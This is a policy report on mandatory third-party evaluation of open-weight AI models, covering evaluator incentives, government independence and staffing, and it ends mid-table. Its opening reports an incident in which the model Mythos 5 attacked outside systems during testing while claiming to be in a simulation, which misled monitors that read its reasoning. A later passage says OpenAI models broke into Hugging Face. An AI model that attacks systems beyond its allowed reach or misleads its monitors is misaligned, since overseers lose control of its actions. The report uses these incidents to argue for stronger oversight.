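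An evaluator should also have to show that it can stop a run in progress. Its monitoring has to cover the model's network activity as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors designed to detect sabotage and recklessness in the written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An accrediting authority could test this ability by placing a harmless imitation of an outside system within a model's reach and timing how long the evaluator takes to notice that the model has attacked it.

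A colleague who did not design the test should check that the model can solve each task within the permitted area, that the instructions state where that area ends, and that no fictional company shares its name with a real one. These checks take little effort and would have removed several causes of the 2026 incidents.

To measure the worst case for an open-weight model, the evaluator has to make a version with its refusals removed and its dangerous skills improved. If someone stole that version, the evaluator would have caused a worse release than the one it was assessing. It would also need to keep the altered weights on isolated machines, limit who could copy them and prove that it had deleted them afterwards.

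Developers have begun to set such conditions for their partners. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Under a mandate, the licensing authority would have to set the conditions instead, and apply them to government laboratories too. UK AISI has already accepted some outside scrutiny, as it plans to have METR review its incident.

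### Which evaluator can do which tests

Tests that depend on secret information about weapons or hostile groups must stay under government control. This applies most clearly to nuclear weapons, because American law restricts design information even when a private person produces it. The government can still use contractors with security clearances, and private organisations already manage most of the American nuclear laboratories. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' association Frontier Model Forum, agrees that outside help is particularly valuable here, because companies may lack the data and expertise to test classified subjects themselves.

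Private evaluators can do much of the rest at least as well. They can run public hacking benchmarks, measure refusals and compare a new model with existing ones. The work on GLM-5.2 suggests they can also publish sooner, and SaferAI reported on biological capability, which the government's public assessment did not cover. METR's investigation shows a private organisation can examine a developer's internal records in depth if the contract is broad enough. A private evaluator is also more credible when investigating a government laboratory's mistakes.

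Neither kind of evaluator has shown that it can reliably predict what a skilled misuser will achieve with a full-sized model several months after release. OpenAI's study came closest, but OpenAI was testing its own model. GLM-5.3 has since shown how quickly further training can change what a misuser can achieve. A government institute or a private firm could attempt a study like OpenAI's if it had the computing power and staff who knew how to train large models.

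Evaluators also cannot yet rule out deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Open weights make it easier to catch a developer that submits a safer version for testing than the one it releases, because once the model is public, an evaluator can check within minutes whether the published file is identical to the one it tested.

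## When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator skilled enough to find a dangerous ability in a model may still have a financial reason to play it down. Under the FRONTIER Act, the EU's code of practice and a White House accord of September 2026, the developer picks its own outside evaluator and normally pays for the evaluation. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small, which leaves them financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

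### What a harsh report costs the evaluator

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator expects $5 million in future fees from a developer and believes a harsh report would bring a 40% chance of losing them, for an expected cost of $2 million. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost licences and reputation, for an expected cost of $1 million. The evaluator can therefore expect to be $1 million better off writing the lenient report.

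An evaluator no longer profits from leniency once the chance of exposure exceeds 10%. It also doesn't profit from leniency if the developer cannot choose its evaluator, because a harsh report then puts no fees at risk.

| Situation | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, 5% chance of exposure | $2 million | $1 million | Leniency |
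| Developer chooses, 15% chance of exposure | $2 million | $3 million | Honesty |
| Developer cannot choose, 5% chance of exposure | $0 | $1 million | Honesty |
| Developer chooses, 15% chance of exposure, evaluator has only $13 million to lose | $2 million | $1.95 million | Leniency, narrowly |

The last row matters because an evaluator cannot lose more than it has. AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, wants to raise $13 million to employ 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A threat that would deter a large accounting firm may not deter an organisation of that size.

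Without falsifying anything, a lenient evaluator could test an open-weight model as shipped, report its refusal rate, and skip the weeks of further training that would show what an attacker with the weights could make it do. Even a developer with nothing to hide might prefer that evaluation, since it is cheaper and finishes sooner.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that payment arrangements change what evaluators report comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and sent the results to the regulator.

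The system's rules already included several safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

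The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
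- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

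Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the work, and repeat measurements are a weak deterrent while a reputation for leniency still wins clients. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether an industry would accept a levy.

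Factory emissions are much easier to re-measure than an AI model's abilities. An accuracy bonus, paid when an evaluator's results agree with a re-check, would penalise an evaluator who drew out an ability that the re-checker missed. Random assignment, central payment and repeat tests would transfer to AI more easily than this bonus.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show how a similar arrangement can fail on a far larger scale. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were building from home loans. The three largest agencies increased their combined revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating such complex products, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated about 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in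 2006 and 2007, and Moody's later had to downgrade more than 5,000.

*Ratings Reform* (2011), by the law professor John Coffee, attributes the rating agencies' weak incentive to be accurate to fees from the issuers they rated, limited competition and near-immunity from lawsuits. Poor statistical models of the housing market probably contributed too, so the crisis does not isolate the effect of payment as the Gujarat trial does. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, comes closer by comparing the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

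Coffee (2008) also told the Senate that many institutional investors could buy a bond only if it had an investment-grade rating. Issuers would therefore have kept hiring an agency even if everybody knew that its ratings were inflated. A law that obliges developers to hire an IVO creates the same captive demand. King, who defends the FRONTIER Act, expects incompetent evaluators to lose clients. But an evaluator known for leniency might gain clients, so the licensing authority would have to remove it.

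### Conflict rules in the FRONTIER Act

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives has stricter payment rules for the annual compliance audit than for the more important work of IVOs. In the audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment or its size depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains no such ban, though the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them and could include one.

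Even so, a ban on result-based pay would not solve the problem in the worked example, where the developer pays the same fee for a harsh report as for a lenient one and the evaluator loses money by failing to win later contracts. To prevent that loss, the law would have to stop developers from dismissing an IVO after an unfavourable report, perhaps by fixing the IVO's term or requiring the Under Secretary to approve any change. The bill's section on IVOs does neither. The small number of customers makes the problem worse. If six developers paying equal fees were divided evenly among three IVOs, each IVO would lose half its income when one client left.

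The bill's immunity for licensed IVOs also leaves them little to fear from the courts. Even victims who fit its narrow exception would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a company that lost $2 billion in an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all. Coffee warned that rating agencies had less incentive to be diligent if they did not fear liability to investors, and the same reasoning applies to IVOs. There is a case for some protection, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any small evaluator and few would apply for a licence on those terms. A cap on damages would protect evaluators while preserving more of their incentive to be careful than the bill's immunity does.

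Defenders of IVOs reply that a licence changes the evaluator's incentives. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan for letting developers hire their own auditors, and prefers evaluators with a government licence and rules to protect their financial independence. Under FRONTIER, developers would also hire their own IVOs, but the Under Secretary could revoke a licence or order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence from the AI industry. Defenders can also point out that little outside checking exists today. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing.

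This is a serious reply, since these powers would make exposure both more likely and more damaging. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and the regulator gave most of their reports only a cursory review because it assumed they were inaccurate. FRONTIER leaves repeat assessments to the Under Secretary's discretion, and the clause does not require a different IVO to carry them out. Requiring another evaluator to repeat a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would be a stronger deterrent than a power that a busy office might rarely use.

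### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 leaves more to the companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

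At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to "aim" for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, 2026). The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, and a company that missed its own deadlines would face no penalty. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

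The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls, a month after they hire the people who will assess those controls. An auditor that arrives early could help improve the standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design.

An auditor that reports to an independent board committee has some protection from managers who want to launch a product. Listed companies use a similar arrangement for their financial audits. But under the accord, the report goes to the company's own board, so outsiders may never see it and leniency is unlikely to be exposed. Testers can face considerable pressure. Duball recounts a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing and that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its models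 broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor might find it hard to insist on more time if the same executives could replace it.

The accord does not require developers to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, so Meta or Nvidia, which have both published open weights, could publish a new model before its audit is finished.

### Mandatory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls it a key design flaw that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would assess the risk and back their assessments with their own capital.

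Suppose an insurer believes a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage. It expects to pay out $10 million a year and charges $15 million. If the true chance is 4%, the expected payout is $40 million and the insurer loses $25 million a year on average. It therefore has good reason to pay for an accurate assessment. An IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee unless somebody exposed the error.

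Insurers may also invest in safety measures that no single customer would pay for. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, which does little for the owner's finances but benefits an insurer that covers the whole street. An insurer of several AI developers might fund research into safeguards for the same reason.

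Some disasters would be too large for private insurers to cover. Trout (2024) proposes a disaster insurance programme, involving a government agency, that developers would have to join if they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk.

Insurers of AI developers would still have to hire or train evaluators, but those evaluators would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their business customers use, or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and the industry still never built the means to verify customers' security.

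Open-weight models are harder to insure than closed ones. The insurer of a closed model can offer cover for a year, watch what happens, and demand changes before it renews the policy. Published weights can cause harm long after a policy has expired, and investigators may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model. If the fee depended only on the amount of computing, as it might under Trout's proposal, a developer would pay the same whether it published the weights or kept them on its own servers. An insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion also has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. A laboratory that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay the premium, so compulsory insurance could effectively ban some fairly safe releases.

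### Assignment, pooled fees and rotation

A regulator could apply the Gujarat approach to AI more directly. A developer planning to publish weights would notify the regulator and pay a set fee into a common fund. The regulator would pick an evaluator at random from the accredited ones with the right expertise and enough free staff, and the fund would pay the evaluator a price fixed in advance. The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. FRONTIER would have the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to pay for their registration, and Congress could extend that power to pay for evaluations. The fees could rise with revenue, so a non-profit laboratory would pay much less than Meta.

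Random assignment has drawbacks. If only two accredited evaluators can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a lottery between them achieves little. A developer may also have good reasons to refuse a particular evaluator, such as a recent security breach. The regulator could let a developer object once, with stated reasons, which would protect the developer without letting it reject evaluators until it got a lenient one. Assignment also gives officials influence over evaluators' income, which could expose evaluators to political pressure.

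Rotation, which makes a developer change evaluators every few years, is a weaker remedy on its own. The three-year limit in Gujarat did not prevent widespread false reporting, because an auditor who has to leave one client still wants the next to hear that it is easy to work with. Rotation also wastes the evaluator's knowledge of the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for the auditors of listed companies around 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation would work better alongside assignment, because it could then keep an evaluator from growing too close to one developer without letting the developer choose the replacement.

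Donations can free an organisation from relying on developers' fees, but donors have their own interests. According to Fortune, AVERI's funders include Fathom, which promotes IVOs; the AI Underwriting Company; and current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies. This doesn't show that AVERI's work is biased, but an evaluator with a similar mix of donors would need to disclose it.

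### Does publishing the weights keep evaluators honest?

Anyone can repeat the tests once a model's weights are public, so releasing them should raise the chance that someone exposes a lenient report. In the worked example, an increase from 5% to 15% would make an honest report more profitable for the evaluator than a lenient one, even though the developer still chose the evaluator.

That increase is plausible for a famous model. Two security companies tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release without being required to. A release from an obscure laboratory may attract no independent tests. A proper test of tamper resistance also takes computing power and skilled staff that few volunteers have.

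The original report must also contain a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Another laboratory could check a claim that restoring a model's dangerous biological knowledge would take at least 5,000 steps of further training, but not a claim that the developer had achieved "acceptable" mitigation. FRONTIER would let developers redact details of their safeguards from the public version of an IVO's report, which may be necessary for security but makes such checks harder. An evaluator could also defend a mistaken report by arguing that the attack relied on a method nobody knew at the time. To settle that dispute, the evaluator would need to have recorded which methods it tried, when, and how much computing it used.

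The developer's incentives weaken the discipline further. A developer that mainly wants to publish quickly may not mind if outsiders discredit the favourable report a month after the release. It might even hire the same evaluator again, and the evaluator would profit from its reputation for leniency as long as it kept its licence. Duflo and colleagues identified this weakness in re-checks without random assignment.

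Public re-checks also catch mistakes only in models that are released. If an evaluator wrongly judges a model too dangerous and the developer withholds it, outsiders don't get the weights they would need to show the error. An evaluator that feared public embarrassment more than losing a client could therefore become too strict. To guard against this, the regulator would have to arrange confidential re-checks of some unfavourable reports.

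Publication probably disciplines evaluators of prominent open-weight models more than evaluators of closed ones, but it does not replace independent assignment. It also makes Gujarat's re-checks easier to copy. A regulator could pay a second evaluator to repeat the tests on a random fifth of published models without asking any developer for access. It could then consider the results when deciding whether to renew the first evaluator's licence.

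## When the evaluator answers to the government of the day

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for contracts, so it has no commercial reason to write a lenient report. But a president or minister can replace its director, redirect its staff and decide what it publishes. By most accounts, all of this happened to the American centre, now CAISSI, between April and November 2026.

### The American centre in 2026

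In April Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the centre's director. Burns started on a Monday and had lost the job by Thursday. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), that the White House had pushed Burns out and that officials were concerned about the link to Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) also cites unnamed sources, who said the Commerce Department changed its mind and selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

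In May the department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new executive order. The Journal's sources were unnamed too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

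Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and the changes of director. By then Fall had also left, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna called the departure a resignation in one passage of his letter and a White House ousting in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

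In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials, also anonymous, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

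The centre has kept publishing some research, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 published after the reported order, and on 24 November the centre published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But every model assessment on the list since June concerns a Chinese model. Whatever the order said, the centre has continued to inform the public about the dangers of Chinese models but has said little about American ones, except as comparisons.

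Critics of the White House link told the Associated Press that the administration might change or tone down findings to suit its politics or the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its AI oversight. Others see an opportunity, because officials who work near the president may gain prominence and perhaps more money.

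The hopeful reading has some support. In June the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, yet Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. A mandate for open weights would need an evaluator whose warnings reach decision-makers before a model's weights are released. But Cairncross, one of the two officials who could give the centre that influence, was reportedly among those who told it to stop publishing. The move could easily produce an evaluator that the president listens to but whose work nobody else can check. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed, so interference with the results themselves, rather than with their publication, remains unproven.

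### Testing a rival country's models

The centre's mandate includes promoting American interests. NIST describes the centre's tasks as assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. When the centre published its study of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

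Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused the centre of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the centre's study contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair complaint about Lutnick's statement, but a weaker one about the measurements. A model can be easy to jailbreak or hijack without containing a backdoor, and a business choosing a model would want to know about those weaknesses.

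The choice of tests is more open to criticism. In its 2025 study, the centre counted how often models repeated inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The centre did not report a matching count for misleading claims that Washington favours. A Chinese institute that tested only for those claims might well get the opposite ranking.

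The centre's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good defence of its methods. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, ran the model on the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. British tests of GLM-5.2 gave a similar picture of its hacking ability, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) highlighted the British finding that open models were catching up. The two governments would be unlikely to agree on that if they wanted to belittle Chinese models.

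Even careful methods leave room for judgement. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro, covering five subjects, and gave each subject equal weight when it estimated how far the model trailed American ones. The single benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning therefore each counted for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics benchmarks shared another fifth. By a rough calculation, half the weight fell on the three benchmarks where V4 Pro was furthest behind GPT-5.5, two of which CAISI had built. This is not evidence of bias, because equal weighting is a natural choice and DeepSeek had left all three out of its own report. But a different reasonable choice would have produced a different gap, and outsiders cannot fully check a benchmark whose questions are secret.

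Political pressure can also make reports on foreign models milder. Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in the AI Action Plan. The reason is not public. A government could have a motive to drop such findings if it wanted better relations with Beijing, or to stress them during a trade dispute.

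Government influence over the evaluator would matter more under a mandate, because a government could use the test to delay a foreign model's release and protect its own companies. The law could require the evaluator to run the same tests on domestic and foreign open-weight models and publish both sets of results. An allied institute, preferably from a country with no large developer to protect, could repeat the secret benchmarks.

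### When access depends on goodwill

UK AISI tests unreleased models only with the developer's consent, so it might lose access to the next model after a harsh report. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) similarly argues that the American centre's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, because the centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact".

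Most of the British evidence suggests that UK AISI is willing to embarrass the companies it depends on. In the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. The institute's report on an incident in its own testing named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the main offender. No company is known to have withdrawn access in response.

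Some evidence points the other way. When the institute published its first test results in May 2024, it identified five models from major developers only by colour, which told the public little about any particular product. Developers also edit any account of vulnerabilities that appears in their own documents. The most likely forms of deference, such as skipping a test or softening a conclusion, would leave no public trace.

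This dependence on developers for access ends once a model's weights are published. UK AISI could report how easily it got past DeepSeek's refusals without risking anything, since it already had the weights. An institute can therefore be blunter about developers that never cooperate than about those that do. The cooperative ones are mostly American, so deference and national bias could push the results in the same direction. Compulsory access before release would remove most of the problem. Private evaluators face the same problem. Hatheway notes that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from laboratories it works with.

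### The British ministry and the European Commission

UK AISI's parent ministry also promotes the British technology industry. Ministers renamed the institute in 2025 without asking Parliament to change a law, and they could redirect or close it the same way. The institute also has close ties to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer.

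Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence. The British example shows that an evaluator can work closely with the government and still publish critical findings, but not that the institute could withstand a hostile minister. So far its findings have mostly concerned foreign companies, and publishing them has suited British governments that wanted a leading role in AI safety. A damaging report on a company that had just promised a large investment in Britain would be a harder test.

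The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, and it too must both encourage the use of AI and supervise it. But the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so no single national leader can dismiss the Office's head or stop a report. Pressure is more likely to come through bargaining. The Commission negotiates trade with Washington and wants European developers such as Mistral to succeed, so it has reasons to be lenient with both American and European developers. The AI Act's scientific panel can raise an alert about a model even when officials would rather wait, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

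### What would protect a public evaluator?

A founding statute makes an evaluator harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to write the American centre into law. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political influence and a hostile administration. However, a law that only established the centre would not have kept Burns in the job or prevented the president's staff from telling the centre to stop publishing. The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST, to another Commerce office or a standalone agency within the department. Some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. But a move to War or State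 would replace the commercial interest with a military or diplomatic one.

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. Members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic research, have six-year terms by law. The White House dismissed all of them in April 2026, which left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). Since 2020, the US Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts, has stronger protection. The Chancellor cannot dismiss its leaders without the consent of a parliamentary committee. Parliament could give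 UK AISI's director the same protection.

Protected funding would stop a government from cutting an evaluator's budget in response to an embarrassing report. The House bill authorises spending but lets Congress set the amount each year, so it does not provide this protection. A levy on developers would be steadier, provided that neither the companies nor ministers could change the rate in response to a finding.

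A duty to publish would have dealt most directly with the June halt. The law could require a public summary of every completed evaluation by a set date, with dangerous details in a classified annex. Officials who wanted to withhold the summary too would have to give a legislative committee their reasons in writing. General transparency laws are too weak for this purpose. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework, even after an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. For open-weight models, the summary should appear no later than the weights, so that defenders of computer systems learn of a danger by the time attackers get the model.

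Outside review can catch errors that publication alone would miss, because a published summary may omit a test that went badly. On 3 August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in its benchmarking, and under what legal authority. Reviewers with security clearances could compare the full results with the public summary, and an allied institute could repeat some of the tests. Congress can also ask questions, but letters have limited force. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and more than two months later the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent director.

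## Whether enough qualified evaluators exist

Protecting an evaluator from the influence of developers and ministers achieves little if it has too few staff to test a model before the weights are released. At present, evaluators' resources are poorly matched to their legal powers. The British institute has by far the most testers but cannot require developers to hand over a model. The American centre has the least money, though OpenAI's plan would put it in charge of mandatory testing.

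### Government budgets and staff

The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. As a rough guide to staffing costs, the audit non-profit AVERI budgets $13 million for 14 people over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI could afford about 21 people for all its work, which includes writing standards and dealing with foreign governments as well as testing.

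Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's research supercomputers. It also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, some of whom may later become evaluators. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over four years, that would raise the institute's annual funding by almost half. The same package pays for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and will not test models. The lab may well compete with the institute for people who understand both biology and AI.

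The institute started in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of the 2025–26 annual report from DSIT, its parent department. That is about a dozen a year, some tested in much more depth than others. Its staff also study how to make models safer, so its hundred technical staff should not all be counted as testers.

The EU AI Office has more than 140 employees, but Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027, for a total of about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people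 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office on cases, but it cannot replace staff who spend six weeks testing a model.

A funded post can still be hard to fill. Applications to be the EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* the following year. The Office eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

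### Private evaluators

A rough count gives about ten private organisations that have publicly tested leading models or supplied tests to their developers. Most are specialists:

- **Hacking:** Irregular, and the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep.
- **Biology:** SecureBio.
- **Autonomy and deception:** METR and Apollo Research.
- **Safeguards and general behaviour:** FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Transluce.
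- **Both hacking and biology:** SaferAI.

The non-profits among the ten evaluators have at most a few dozen staff each. None of the ten has publicly shown that it can do everything a full open-weight evaluation requires, which includes retraining a large model to be as dangerous as possible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators fill such gaps by subcontracting and forming consortia. For example, a consortium of Irregular, SecureBio and FAR.AI would cover hacking, biology and safeguards, but would still need people and hardware for the retraining.

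Large firms have many employees, but few have these skills. UL Solutions employs about 15,000 people, almost all of whom work on the safety of ordinary products. Khan concludes that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". A writer from Fathom, which promotes private evaluation by IVOs, largely agrees, saying in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that only "a few independent labs" do this work and that the science falls well short of what serious oversight needs.

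Other rules already create demand for the same people. The White House accord and the Illinois law both call for outside auditors. This work involves less testing than an open-weight mandate would require, but auditors still have to understand what the tests measure to assess a company's safety controls competently.

### How much work a mandate would create

There is no official count of significant open-weight releases in 2026, and the number depends heavily on the definition of "significant". Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, mostly small ones or altered copies of others. A much narrower list comes from the American centre, which published assessments of four open-weight models released between spring and the end of August: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

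Thirty major open-weight releases a year is a reasonable middle estimate. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Ai2 and Arcee AI all publish weights, and three or four major releases from each would total 27 to 36.

The following illustrative calculation assumes that each of the thirty models needs eight testers for six weeks. Six weeks allows for more work than CAISI's 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2, which did not include retraining the model. The team of eight is a guess: three people for hacking, two for biology, two to retrain the model and one to run the computers.

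Thirty such evaluations take 30 × 8 × 6 = 1,440 person-weeks. If each tester spends 40 weeks a year on evaluations and the rest on leave, training and new methods, the evaluator needs 36 full-time testers. At AVERI's planned cost per person, these testers would cost $16.7 million a year, well over the American centre's entire budget.

That average holds only if releases arrive at even intervals. If eight developers submit models in the same six weeks, the evaluator needs 64 testers at once. With 36, it could form four full teams, so four of the models would wait six weeks before testing began. A shortage in a single specialty can be worse. If only four of the 36 testers were biologists, the evaluator could handle two models at a time and about 13 a year, however many hacking experts it employed.

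The workload falls sharply if evaluators fully test only models that are more capable than the best available open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably each set a new record for open models in hacking, and they arrived over about five months, a rate of about ten a year. Evaluators would still have to compare all thirty models with the best available open model to find those ten. If two testers spent a week on each comparison, that would add 60 person-weeks.

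| Models that get a full evaluation | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers | Cost a year | Testers needed at the busiest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
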